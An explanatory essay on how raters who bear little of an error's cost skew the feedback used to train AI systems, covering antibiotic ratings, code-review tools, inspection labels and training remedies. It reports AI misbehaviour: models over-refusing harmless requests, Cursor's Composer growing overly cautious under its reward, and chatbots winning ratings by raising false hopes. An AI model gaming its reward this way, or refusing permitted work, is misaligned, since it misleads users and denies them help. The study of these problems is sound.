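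This evidence doesn't show that patients knowingly disregard antibiotic resistance. Someone who wrongly believes an antibiotic will cure a cold would probably be disappointed not to get one, even if they cared about everyone resistant bacteria might harm. Researchers could tell some patients that the drug won't help them, tell others that it will also make everyone else's infections harder to treat, and see which explanation changes the ratings.

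When the patient is a child, a parent often does the rating, so even the side effects fall on someone other than the rater. *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019), from the infectious disease research centre CIDRAP, reports that providers who prescribed antibiotics to children were more than three times as likely to get five stars.

Ratings can in turn influence doctors. In interviews for *Integrating qualitative research methods into care improvement efforts*, physicians described patients' expectations as the main non-medical pressure to prescribe antibiotics, and also cited satisfaction ratings. But doctors can resist this pressure. Those in the practice that Kambam and colleagues studied had been trained in when to prescribe antibiotics and how to explain a refusal. They prescribed antibiotics in 15 percent of rated visits, compared with 66 percent in the 2018 study,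 and still got five stars from more than 95 percent of patients.

Kambam and colleagues question whether a gap of about five percentage points is meaningful when nearly everyone gives five stars. It may not be meaningful for a doctor, but it could matter a lot for an AI system trained on the ratings, because a standard reward model learns differences in log odds. On that scale, the gap between an antibiotic and no prescription is 1.37 in the 2018 study and 1.25 in the 2024 study, so a model would learn nearly the same preference from either set of ratings.

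Nobody in these studies trained a system on the ratings, but the formula for ideal training with a penalty shows what could happen. Suppose a model starts out prescribing an antibiotic half the time and nothing the other half, with a penalty weight of 0.5, as in the phone example. After training, it would prescribe antibiotics in 94 percent of cases with the 2018 ratings and 92 percent with the 2024 ratings, even though all the patients in the 2024 study had conditions that antibiotics don't treat.

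## Code review and fault alerts

Suppose an automated tool warns a programmer that a new version of an order form will crash if a customer leaves one field empty. Dealing with the warning takes the programmer's time now. If the programmer ignores it, customers lose their orders later and another team may have to find the cause. A factory operator who stops a production line over a suspected fault loses output at once, while a faulty part may not fail until it reaches a customer.

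### Google's "effective false positives"

Static analysis tools look for bugs in code without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes how the company decided which of these tools to keep. It calls a warning an "effective false positive" if developers took no positive action after seeing it. This includes correct warnings that developers ignored because they didn't understand them, but not incorrect warnings that still led developers to make the code more readable.

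Google showed many of the warnings during code review, when a colleague checks a change before it joins the shared code. Developers could click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each warning. If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks rose above 10 percent for an analyzer, the team turned it off until its author improved it. Google had good reason to limit false alarms, because they had already made developers lose confidence in an earlier tool, FindBugs. But the rule did not account for bugs that an analyzer missed, because developers could click only on warnings that appeared.

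One check warned programmers who had passed the wrong number of values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, someone clicked "Not useful" and reported that the warning was wrong. The warning was right every time, and the complaints stopped once the team reworded it. Programmers had given correct warnings negative labels because they misunderstood them, not because they were indifferent to customers.

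During one week in May 2009, Google's engineers reviewed 3,954 FindBugs warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 of them but fixed only 640. So engineers thought at least 1,106 of the problems were worth reporting but didn't fix them. A system that used fixes as labels would count them all as false alarms. Some may have deserved a low priority, since testing and review had probably already caught the worst bugs in that code.

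### How a correct warning becomes a negative label

Suppose the warning about the order form is certainly correct. The fix would take the programmer an hour, while the crash would cost nine hours in total, nearly all of it other people's time. If the programmer counts a tenth of that cost, the crash weighs only 0.9 hours, so ignoring the warning seems slightly better than fixing the bug. A tool that learns from the programmer's reaction would then go wrong as follows:

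1. The programmer finishes the change without fixing the bug.
2. The software records that the warning led to no action and gives it a negative label.
3. A model trained on many such labels learns to give similar warnings a low score.
4. The tool hides low-scoring warnings from everyone, including programmers who would have fixed the bug.

A quicker fix might change this label, but stronger evidence that the warning is correct would not, because the programmer already believes it. If the fix took half an hour, the same programmer would make it whenever the chance of a crash was above 56 percent, while someone who counted everyone's costs would make it above 6 percent. The labels therefore depend partly on how long a fix takes, and a model trained on them may learn to favour warnings about problems that are quick to fix.

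### Coding tools that learn from programmers' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described three products that use programmers' reactions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) covers a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) covers an AI agent that writes code on request. *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* (Zhao) covers an AI code reviewer. The software company Atlassian has described a "comment ranker", a model that decides which comments from Atlassian's AI reviewer to post.

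| Product | What the company tried to improve | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab (September 2025) | How often programmers accept its suggestions | 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate |
| Cursor Composer (March 2026) | Users' responses to its work | Edits that stay in the code up 2.3%; dissatisfied follow-up messages down 3.1% |
| Cursor Bugbot (April 2026) | How often developers resolve the bugs it reports before they merge a change | Rate up from 52% to 78% since July 2025 |
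| Atlassian's comment ranker (2025) | How often authors change a line after a comment on it | Rate of 40–45%, close to the rate for human reviewers' comments |

Neither company reported whether the number of defects found after release had changed.

For Tab, Cursor gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and zero if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

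$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p),$$

which is positive when $p$ is above 25 percent. The results suggest that training worked as intended. With 21 percent fewer suggestions and a 28 percent higher acceptance rate, programmers would accept about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and have fewer to reject.

But a programmer may accept a suggestion without noticing a bug in it, and the model would still receive the full 0.75. Suppose one accepted suggestion in 20 contains a bug that later does 20 units of harm to other people, measured on the same scale. The average accepted suggestion would then do 1.0 of harm and 0.75 of benefit, and training would still encourage the model to make more such suggestions.

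Acceptance can be a poor guide even to what helps the programmer. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict which suggestions from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, programmers would accept. They then used a version of it to choose how much of a correct solution to suggest for each of 164 programming problems. When the programmer had already written the first lines, the model often ranked a fragment above the full solution. For at least 40 problems, the highest-ranked suggestion was only the first token, a single word or symbol. A short fragment is more likely to be right, so programmers accept it more readily, but it saves them little work.

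Mozannar and colleagues also tested how many suggestions a tool could hide without losing useful ones. In data from 535 programmers, it could have hidden 53 percent of suggestions, and the programmers had rejected 91 percent of those. But the hidden suggestions would also have included about a fifth of the ones the programmers accepted, because they accepted only 22.5 percent of all suggestions.

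Composer's training shows more directly what can happen when a reward leaves out a cost. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward, since edits would otherwise have fallen steeply. The reward function, rather than a user's small share of the costs, made the model too cautious. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, so that feedback wouldn't reflect a defect that appears weeks later.

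### AI reviewers and ignored comments

Cursor uses much the same definition as Google but drops the word "effective". It counts every reported bug that developers leave unresolved as a false positive. By that definition, 48 percent of Bugbot's reports in July 2025 were false positives. Sonar, which sells a static analysis tool, reports a false positive rate of 3.2 percent, based on users' feedback on more than 137 million issues in 2025. Sonar's tool is different, and its rate also covers only issues that users reviewed, so a warning that everyone ignored would not raise it.

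Cursor raised Bugbot's resolution rate to 78 percent by experimenting with changes to the tool and keeping those that increased the rate. Cursor says that Bugbot also found more bugs over this period, so the rate did not rise just because Bugbot reported less. Since April 2026, Bugbot has turned developers' downvotes and replies into rules for later reviews. It also learns from human reviewers' comments about bugs it missed, but these comments cover only the bugs that a reviewer notices before the change goes live.

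Atlassian trained its comment ranker on more than 53,000 comments. A comment got a positive label if the code's author later changed the line it referred to, and a negative label otherwise. A comment would therefore get a negative label if the author fixed the problem elsewhere in the code, and a positive one if the author changed the line for an unrelated reason. The ranker's input also includes only the comment, not the code, so it can learn what kinds of comments authors tend to act on but not whether a comment is correct.

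At Atlassian, only about 45 percent of human reviewers' comments led to a change on the same line. It is unlikely that all the other comments were wrong, so the lack of a change doesn't show that a comment was wrong. Explicit reactions might be clearer, but they are scarcer. *HalluJudge* (2026) collected 2,000 comments from Atlassian's AI reviewer and found developer feedback on only 557.

Reactions also vary by developer and project. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers and projects that had accepted more suggestions in the past tended to accept new ones more often. Some developers may be less willing to act because other people would bear the consequences of the defect, but none of these studies measured that. They show that tools change when companies optimize for developers' reactions. The claim that developers' small share of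 the costs skews those reactions still rests on an argument about incentives. The test suggested for chatbot users would work here too, with one group of developers who must repair escaped defects and another who need not.

### What reverts can and cannot reveal

A company could also look for signs of trouble after a change goes live, such as reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed changes, rose from an average of 21 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly.

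This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would probably have undone many more changes if AI had regularly broken the product in obvious ways. But a defect leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of fixing the defect. A billing error that overcharges a few customers by small amounts may go unnoticed for months. Changes from the last weeks of the study also had little time to cause noticeable problems.

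Developers often repair a defect with a new change, which would count as a bug fix. He and colleagues estimated that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code. In a separate check, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

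The number of faults can also grow while the share of faulty changes stays steady or falls. On the same estimates, each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts. Customers care how many faulty changes reach them, and sound changes elsewhere do not make up for a crash.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent. If human review declined in the same way on a team whose AI reviewer learns from colleagues' comments about bugs it missed, the AI would have fewer comments to learn from.

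### Inspectors' labels on the production line

Factories use cameras and software to check the soldering on circuit boards. The software raises many false alarms, so an operator looks at everything it flags and labels it a defect or a false call. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, trained models on such labels to filter out false calls before they reached the operator. They wanted the filter to remove at least 40 percent of the false calls and no more than 1 percent of the real defects.

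They developed and tested the models on the first half of the data, then checked how the models would have performed in five later periods. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Model | Defects let through, first test | False calls removed, first test | Defects let through, later periods | False calls removed, later periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced random forest | 0.8% | 80% | 5.3–9.4% | 42–78% |
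| Random forest | 1.0% | 90% | 10.2–15.0% | 40–76% |

Both models met the targets at first but let through far too many defects in every later period. Pfab and Rothering blame changes in the data over time, and nothing in their results suggests that operators labelled carelessly because someone else would have to deal with the defects.

Whether the filter is worth using despite these escapes depends on how much each one costs. Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 flagged solder joints are defective. At the rates for the first later period, the balanced random forest would save operators about 6,700 needless inspections and let through about seven defects, or one for every 900 or so inspections saved. The filter would save money if an escaped defect cost nine times as much as an inspection, but perhaps not if the defect could stop a customer's production line.

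These rates treat the operators' labels as correct, so the filter counts as correct when it repeats an operator's mistake, as a triage model does when it is scored against nurses' decisions. Factories may also check one kind of operator error more than the other. In the factory that *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023) describes, a second operator used a microscope to examine every connection that the first had labelled "bad", but not those labelled "good". The second operator could therefore catch needless rejections but not missed defects. The researchers proposed training a model to predict the first operator's labels.

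*A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025) found that most of its system's apparent false alarms were faint but real defects in images that inspectors had labelled "good". These misses do not show that the inspectors cared too little. *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (2022) points to fatigue, which makes defects easier to overlook as they become rarer. Pressure to keep a line running could have the same effect, but none of these studies compared inspectors who faced different amounts of that pressure.

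A factory that filters out false calls, like a hospital that hides alerts, stops collecting the labels that would reveal new mistakes. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) describes a system for particle-detector sensors that still collects some of them. Inspectors see every image the model flags and 10 percent of those it considers normal, and the model trains on their verdicts. When people labelled all 5,030 images from one set of scans, the model had flagged 6.25 percent of the normal images and missed 12 of the images with anomalies (2.54 percent). In everyday use, a 10 percent sample would show inspectors only about one of those 12.

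## Changing who rates and what they see

A developer who suspects that raters' stakes are distorting their ratings can show them more information before they rate, wait for real outcomes, recruit different people or change how raters are paid. The choice depends on what the ratings are for.

### What a rating is for

The simplest of the three purposes Coyne distinguishes is extending the designers' own judgment. OpenAI's researchers said they trained InstructGPT, an early model, to match their own preferences. When choosing annotators, they counted it against candidates who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. Close agreement keeps annotators' own stakes out of the labels, but if the designers neglect third parties, the labels will reproduce that neglect more faithfully.

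Ratings can also be evidence of a fact, such as whether a patient needs urgent care. A rater's lopsided stake is then a bias to correct, and the developer can choose better-informed raters, adjust for the stake or check the ratings against outcomes. If the ratings are evidence of what a community believes, such as whether it finds a word offensive, the developer needs a representative sample, and self-interest may be part of the opinion the developer is trying to measure.

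Under the authority model, raters decide what the system should do, for instance whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy. Raters are entitled to vote for their own interests, so a chatbot user who votes for permissive answers has not made an error that the developer should correct. The problem is who got a vote, so if only users voted on requests to recover messages from a phone, the developer should give phone owners a vote too rather than adjust the users' votes on the owners' behalf.

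Coyne recommends rating each quality separately. For example, the accuracy of instructions for recovering messages is a question of fact, but deciding whether to give them to someone who might be a snoop may call for a vote. Coyne also warns against presenting raters as independent while removing those who disagree with the designers, because this makes the raters look responsible for the designers' choices.

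The table shows how each remedy would affect the threshold formula.

| Remedy | What changes | Does the rater bear more of the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Show simulated consequences | The estimated chance of harm, and perhaps concern for others | No |
| Wait for real outcomes | The information behind the label | Only if the harm reaches the rater before the rating |
| Add affected people | Whose costs the pool counts | Existing raters do not, but the new ones may |
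| Pay for accuracy | What the rater gains or loses from each answer | Yes, through pay |

### Showing consequences before the rating

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which raters see a likely outcome before they judge a chatbot. Their main test used online shopping:

1. A simulated shopper with a fixed requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, talks to the chatbots of two shops. Each chatbot can see the full details of three products, but the shopper can't.
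2. The shopper buys a product or leaves.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
4. The shopper says which shop gave better service.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these preferences.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step, so a chatbot can earn a good rating by raising false hopes. In the new method, the outcome does not depend on what the chatbot claimed, so a false claim about the resolution no longer helps. The simulation does not have to be very accurate. When the researchers simulated outcomes with the small chatbot's own underlying model, instead of one ten times as large, training still produced a chatbot that left shoppers better off on average than buying nothing.

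Two hundred people then used chatbots trained in the two ways. A suitable purchase scored up to 1 depending on its price, an unsuitable one scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
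| Regret rate, based on choosing to return the item | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings hardly differ, so a developer who looked only at them would have missed the damage. But the training feedback came from a language model rather than people. In a separate check, the model's preferences matched those of the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, which is encouraging, though the test was small.

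The method still misses any harm that the simulation leaves out. In one failure, a shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot trained on hindsight recommended a suitable model for $950 without mentioning another for $770. The shopper would have learned that the purchase met the requirement, but not that it was a poor deal. Shoppers who bought nothing learned nothing further, so a chatbot would not be rated lower for wrongly putting them off a good product.

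Harm to other people is missing for a deeper reason. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping the simulation after $N$ steps changes the difference in value between two options by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$, which is below 1, discounts later rewards, and $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards at each step. The error shrinks as the simulation gets longer. But the rewards are the user's own, so even a very long simulation brings in a stranger's losses only as far as the user cares about them.

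*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to simulating harm to third parties. In its system, a language model predicts chains of events that could follow from a piece of advice, identifies the groups affected, and describes each group's likely concerns. A model then revises the advice in light of those concerns, and the researchers can train it on the revisions. In one example, an engineer asks for software that detects emissions tests and adjusts the engine to pass them. The first answer helped the engineer, but the revised answer advised strongly against building the software. The example is based on the Volkswagen scandal, which the model may have recognized even though the researchers removed names and dates.

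GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the revised answers to those from other methods in 50 to 99 percent of comparisons on three safety tests. These results do not show how often the revised answers refused harmless requests. The predicted events could also be wrong, and 71.6 percent of the errors the researchers classified were mistakes about cause and effect.

Neither study had people rate an answer after seeing simulated harm to someone else, so it is unclear how much this would change ratings. In the threshold model, a simulation should help most when the rater has misjudged the facts. Suppose the brother who left his sister to care for their mother thinks there is a 20 percent chance that he was in the wrong, and a simulated account of her week raises this to 60 percent. With a threshold of 53 percent, he would then prefer criticism to approval. A simulation would change the snoop's rating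 only if it made him care more about the phone's owner.

In a fair test, raters would also see what happens when the chatbot refuses to help a relative who wants to rescue family photos. If they saw only the victims of harmful answers, they might learn to approve of needless refusals.

### Waiting for real outcomes

Real outcomes avoid the errors of a simulation, but they are often missing for cases that someone blocked. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a company that makes small loans. The company learns whether an applicant would repay only if a loan officer approves the application. Its records therefore show misses (approved borrowers who don't repay), which mostly hurt the lender, but not false alarms (rejected applicants who would have repaid), which mostly hurt the applicant.

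Other records omit the opposite error. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes a child-protection hotline where the agency observes outcomes only for reports that staff select for further action. The agency can discover that it acted needlessly, but it may never learn that it dismissed a report about a child in danger.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, a model trained on the observed outcomes learns how likely an outcome is among the cases people selected, not among all similar cases. Suppose loan officers approve only the low-income applicants who seem especially reliable in an interview. If the records include incomes but not interview impressions, a model trained on them will underestimate the risk of lending to low-income applicants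 in general.

The missing outcomes also limit how well a developer can compare an AI system with the people it might replace. Suppose the AI would approve 100 applicants whom loan officers rejected, and that a default costs nine units and a wrongful rejection costs one. If all 100 applicants would default, the AI's approvals would cost 900 units more than the officers' rejections. If all would repay, the approvals would cost 100 units less. The developer cannot narrow this range from the records alone. In general, its width is $(F+M)q$, where $F$ and $M$ are the costs of a false alarm and a miss, and $q$ is the number of cases that people blocked and the AI would allow.

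*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes filling the gap by using experts' decisions as labels for cases where they consistently agree, and outcomes for the rest. This is reasonable if the experts agree because the answer is clear, but if they agree because they all escape the same cost, it puts their shared bias back into the labels.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) instead uses disagreement between decision-makers. If chance largely determines which officer handles an application, a lenient officer's approvals reveal outcomes for people whom a strict officer would have rejected. Outcomes remain unknown for applicants whom every officer rejects. When officers rely on information missing from the records, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only partial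 answers for a specific choice of costs.

A randomized trial can do better when people make the final decisions both with and without AI advice. D’Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that shows why. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants:

| Group | Approved | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 600 | 60 | 540 |
| Officers with AI advice | 650 | 70 | 580 |

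Applicants are assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups should contain about the same number of people who would repay a loan. The officers with AI advice approved 40 more of these people, so they must have wrongly rejected about 40 fewer. They also approved ten more people who defaulted. The advice is therefore worthwhile if a default costs less than four times as much as a wrongful rejection, even though nobody observed whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. This assumes that a loan's outcome depends on whether the officer approves it, not on how the officer decided or what happened to other applicants.

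This works less well for chatbots. A trial that answered dangerous requests at random could hurt people who never agreed to take part. Even when a chatbot answers, its developer seldom finds out what happened to the phone's owner. Waiting for outcomes is more promising in hospitals, which can follow up patients, and in software companies, which can trace faults, provided they also check a sample of the cases they would normally ignore.

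### Giving affected people a say

Adding the people who suffer from an error to the pool of raters avoids the need to persuade existing raters to care more about them. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed a method that lets a developer choose whose views count without collecting new labels each time. Their system learns to predict how each person in an existing dataset would rate a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six women and six men, and the system repeatedly draws matching people from the dataset and combines their predicted ratings into a verdict.

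On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the predictions differed from people's actual ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everyone. The improvement was larger for Black raters, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given people's groups but not their individual identities had an overall error of 0.81, which means that much of the improvement came from modeling differences between members of the same group.

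The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The juries in the usable responses had 2.9 times the share of non-White members in the original pool, which was 74 percent White. These juries changed 14 percent of the verdicts. The changed verdicts were not necessarily better. They may not even have been more cautious, because members of targeted groups are not always stricter than outsiders.

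Coyne classifies jury learning under the authority model, but it fits imperfectly because the developer chooses the jury and the jurors never see the comment. A predicted rating can be useful evidence of what someone would think, but it is a weak substitute for their vote.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* gives a way to measure what a new rater contributes. It defines the effect of including person $n$ on the welfare of person $m$ as

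$$\Gamma_{n,m} = U_m(\hat\theta) - U_m(\hat\theta_{-n}),$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the result of training on everyone's data and $\hat\theta_{-n}$ is the result without $n$. A positive value means that $m$ benefits from $n$'s participation.

In the earlier example, 100 raters produced a model that answered the phone question 51 percent of the time. Suppose 20 phone owners join them, each counting the full cost of a miss and a tenth of the cost of a false alarm. The model would then answer 43 percent of the time, and the average cost per request would fall from about 1.72 to 1.57, compared with 0.70 if the model always refused. Most of the excess cost remains because the owners have only one vote in six and the other raters still outvote them.

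Finding the right people is harder when they don't know they have been harmed. Jury learning can draw only on people already in the dataset. Gordon and colleagues suggest adapting the jury to each comment, for instance by giving women half the seats when a post mentions #MeToo. But a request to recover deleted messages does not reveal who owns the phone, and the owner may never discover that someone read the messages. Asking for volunteers or using complaints would mostly reach people who already know they were harmed.

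A developer could instead recruit people who might be harmed. Anyone with a phone could lose their own messages or have someone else read them. If raters weighed both possibilities in proportion to the damage, their cost shares would be equal and their threshold would be correct. This works less well when the harm falls mainly on a small group, since a random sample would contain few of its members. Coyne notes that a diverse pool may then be more useful than a proportional one for discovering different kinds of harm. Under the authority model, extra seats for a small group need a separate justification, such as protecting it from being permanently outvoted.

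### Paying raters for accuracy

Payment can change what raters gain or lose, but paying them simply for being right can set the wrong threshold. Suppose a rater loses a bonus $c$ for either kind of mistake. The threshold for blocking a request becomes

$$t = \frac{aF + c}{aF + bM + 2c}.$$

As the bonus grows, the threshold approaches 0.50, regardless of how much the errors harm other people. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, an annotator who counts one percent of both costs has the correct threshold of 0.10, but a bonus of 1 would raise it to 0.48. The same bonus would move the threshold of an annotator who mostly feels false alarms only from 0.53 to 0.51.

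Unequal penalties work better. If the second rater loses 1 for each false alarm and 9 for each miss, the threshold falls to 0.17. But the employer must first decide how bad each error is, and needs a reliable way to tell when a rater has made one. If the employer compares answers with expert labels instead, the rater has a reason to copy the experts' threshold, including any bias in it.

Evidence is also mixed on whether bonuses improve accuracy. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half could earn an extra £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10 percent. The offer did not meaningfully change their accuracy or how often they accepted wrong figures.

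If everyone had the same chance of winning, the bonus was worth only 7.5 pence on average, about 4 percent of the £1.95 basic payment. Some errors were also hard to recognize. Participants caught 82 percent of spelling errors such as mixed-up digits, but only 31 percent of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Paying them more would not give them that knowledge. Beck and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which performance pay helped and others in which it did not, so their result does not rule out that a larger or better-designed bonus would help.

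A different part of the experiment gives clearer evidence that raters respond to how much work an answer takes. The researchers required a randomly chosen half of the participants to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. These participants marked figures as wrong slightly less often, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy was 68 percent with the extra work and 66 percent without it, a difference that disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

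Looking for the correct value may also have made participants realize that some figures were right. That could explain why they rejected fewer correct figures, but not why they accepted more wrong ones. The most likely explanation is that the extra work raised their threshold for reporting an error. The experiment did not involve harm to third parties, and nobody trained a model on the labels, but it shows that even a little extra work for the rater can shift ratings when only one answer requires it.

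Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct them. Software companies could likewise have one developer fix a bug and a colleague judge whether the warning about it was useful.

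## Setting the balance of costs outside the ratings

A developer can also keep the same raters and decide separately how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Raters then report only what they are well placed to judge, such as whether an answer is complete or dangerous. The developer sets the trade-off through a numerical limit, a written policy or a correction to the labels.

### Scoring harm separately

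Someone who wants to read another person's messages can truthfully say that instructions for doing so are clear, whatever they think of the phone's owner. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated judgments of helpfulness from judgments of harm. Their paid annotators marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked the answers to each request twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply can rank highest for helpfulness while a refusal ranks highest for harmlessness.

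The researchers trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harm labels. The cost model gives harmful answers scores above zero and safe answers scores below zero. The chatbot's training then aims to

$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d \le 0,$$

where $x$ is a request, $y$ is the chatbot's answer and $d$ is a safety margin that the developer chooses. In other words, the chatbot should be as helpful as possible while its average harm score stays at or below $-d$.

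To enforce the limit, training subtracts $\lambda$ times the harm score from the helpfulness reward. The weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the average harm score is above the limit and falls once it is below, so the developer sets only the limit and $\lambda$ is adjusted during training.

Adjusting the weight on harm, $\lambda$, can correct for raters who understate every harm by the same proportion. If all the harm scores were a tenth of their proper size and $d$ were zero, $\lambda$ would settle ten times higher. Adjusting it can't correct for raters who call dangerous answers safe, because their labels move the zero point of the harm scores.

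Dai and colleagues put a small open model, Alpaca-7B, through three rounds of this training. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53 to 2.5 percent. Human judges also found the final model more helpful, which suggests that it had not just learned to refuse. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or safety, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable weight. Annotators agreed with each other slightly more when they judged helpfulness (69 percent) and safety (67 percent) separately than when they gave a single overall preference (62 percent).

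The limit applies only to the average, so many very safe answers can make up for a few dangerous ones. Dai and colleagues wanted a limit on every answer but found that too hard to guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that tighten the limit. HC-RLHF requires it to hold with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. The paper's own method applies the trade-off while a model generates text and leaves the model unchanged. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) looks for an approach that needs less computation, because Safe RLHF has to train three models.

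### Written rules

Developers can also write down how a model should treat each kind of request and have another language model check its replies. The method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* works as follows:

1. Researchers break the policy into yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as whether it contains a short apology or criticizes the user.
2. For each kind of request, they write rules that say which combinations of statements are ideal, less good or unacceptable.
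3. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a given reply.
4. A simple formula turns these probabilities into a score, with weights that make ideal replies rank highest. Training adds this score to an ordinary helpfulness reward.

People labelled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to tune the checking model's instructions. In one of OpenAI's experiments with human ratings, some annotators had favoured replies that gave people considering self-harm a US hotline number, which is no use in other countries. The annotators had no stake in this error, but the instructions had not covered the case, so they judged it from their own point of view.

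OpenAI compared the rules with safety ratings from experienced annotators. Its first model trained on those ratings refused every harmless request in the test, because the data contained too few examples of low-rated refusals to such requests. The researchers fixed the data and trained again. The table shows the results of a later test on 353 prompts, in which members of the team judged replies without knowing which model had written them.

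| Training data | Harmless requests refused | Replies with disallowed content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Helpfulness data and annotators' safety ratings | 15.3% | 0% |
| Helpfulness data and written rules | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The paper combines the two error rates into an F1 score, which weights them equally and is 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the annotators' ratings. On these prompts, the rules produced about 35 fewer needless refusals but about ten more unsafe replies than the ratings did. The rules therefore produced the better model only if an unsafe reply is less than about 3.6 times as bad as a needless refusal.

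The rules don't set this balance permanently. When OpenAI changed the proportion of requests to refuse and requests to answer during training, the model made one error less often and the other more often.

### Judging the answer instead of the refusal

Rules about when to refuse still depend on guessing what the user intends. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example in which OpenAI's o3 answered a technical question about igniting fireworks. It refused when the same question came in slightly more suspicious wording. Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the content of the answer:

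$$r = h \cdot s.$$

The safety score $s$ runs from 0 for a severe violation of the written policy to 1 for full compliance. The helpfulness score $h$ also runs from 0 to 1, and a reply can earn it by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative.

This suits the phone request, where the chatbot can't tell the relative from the snoop. Advice to contact the manufacturer with proof of ownership may help the relative but is of little use to the snoop.

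Because the reward is a product, a useless refusal scores zero, just like a dangerous answer. The model's caution therefore depends heavily on the score for a helpful alternative. Suppose full instructions score 1 if the checking model accepts them and 0 if it finds a severe violation, while the advice to contact the manufacturer scores 0.5. The instructions have the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a violation is below 50 percent. To lower that threshold to 10 percent, the advice would have to score 0.9. A policy can also make the model more cautious by counting risky instructions as a violation whatever the user's motive.

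Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and the other trained with a new method. On about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts, the new method made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same otherwise, except for a small decline on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. The extra failures were probably minor. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy then judged replies to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90 percent of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87 percent for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the other model's in 30 percent.

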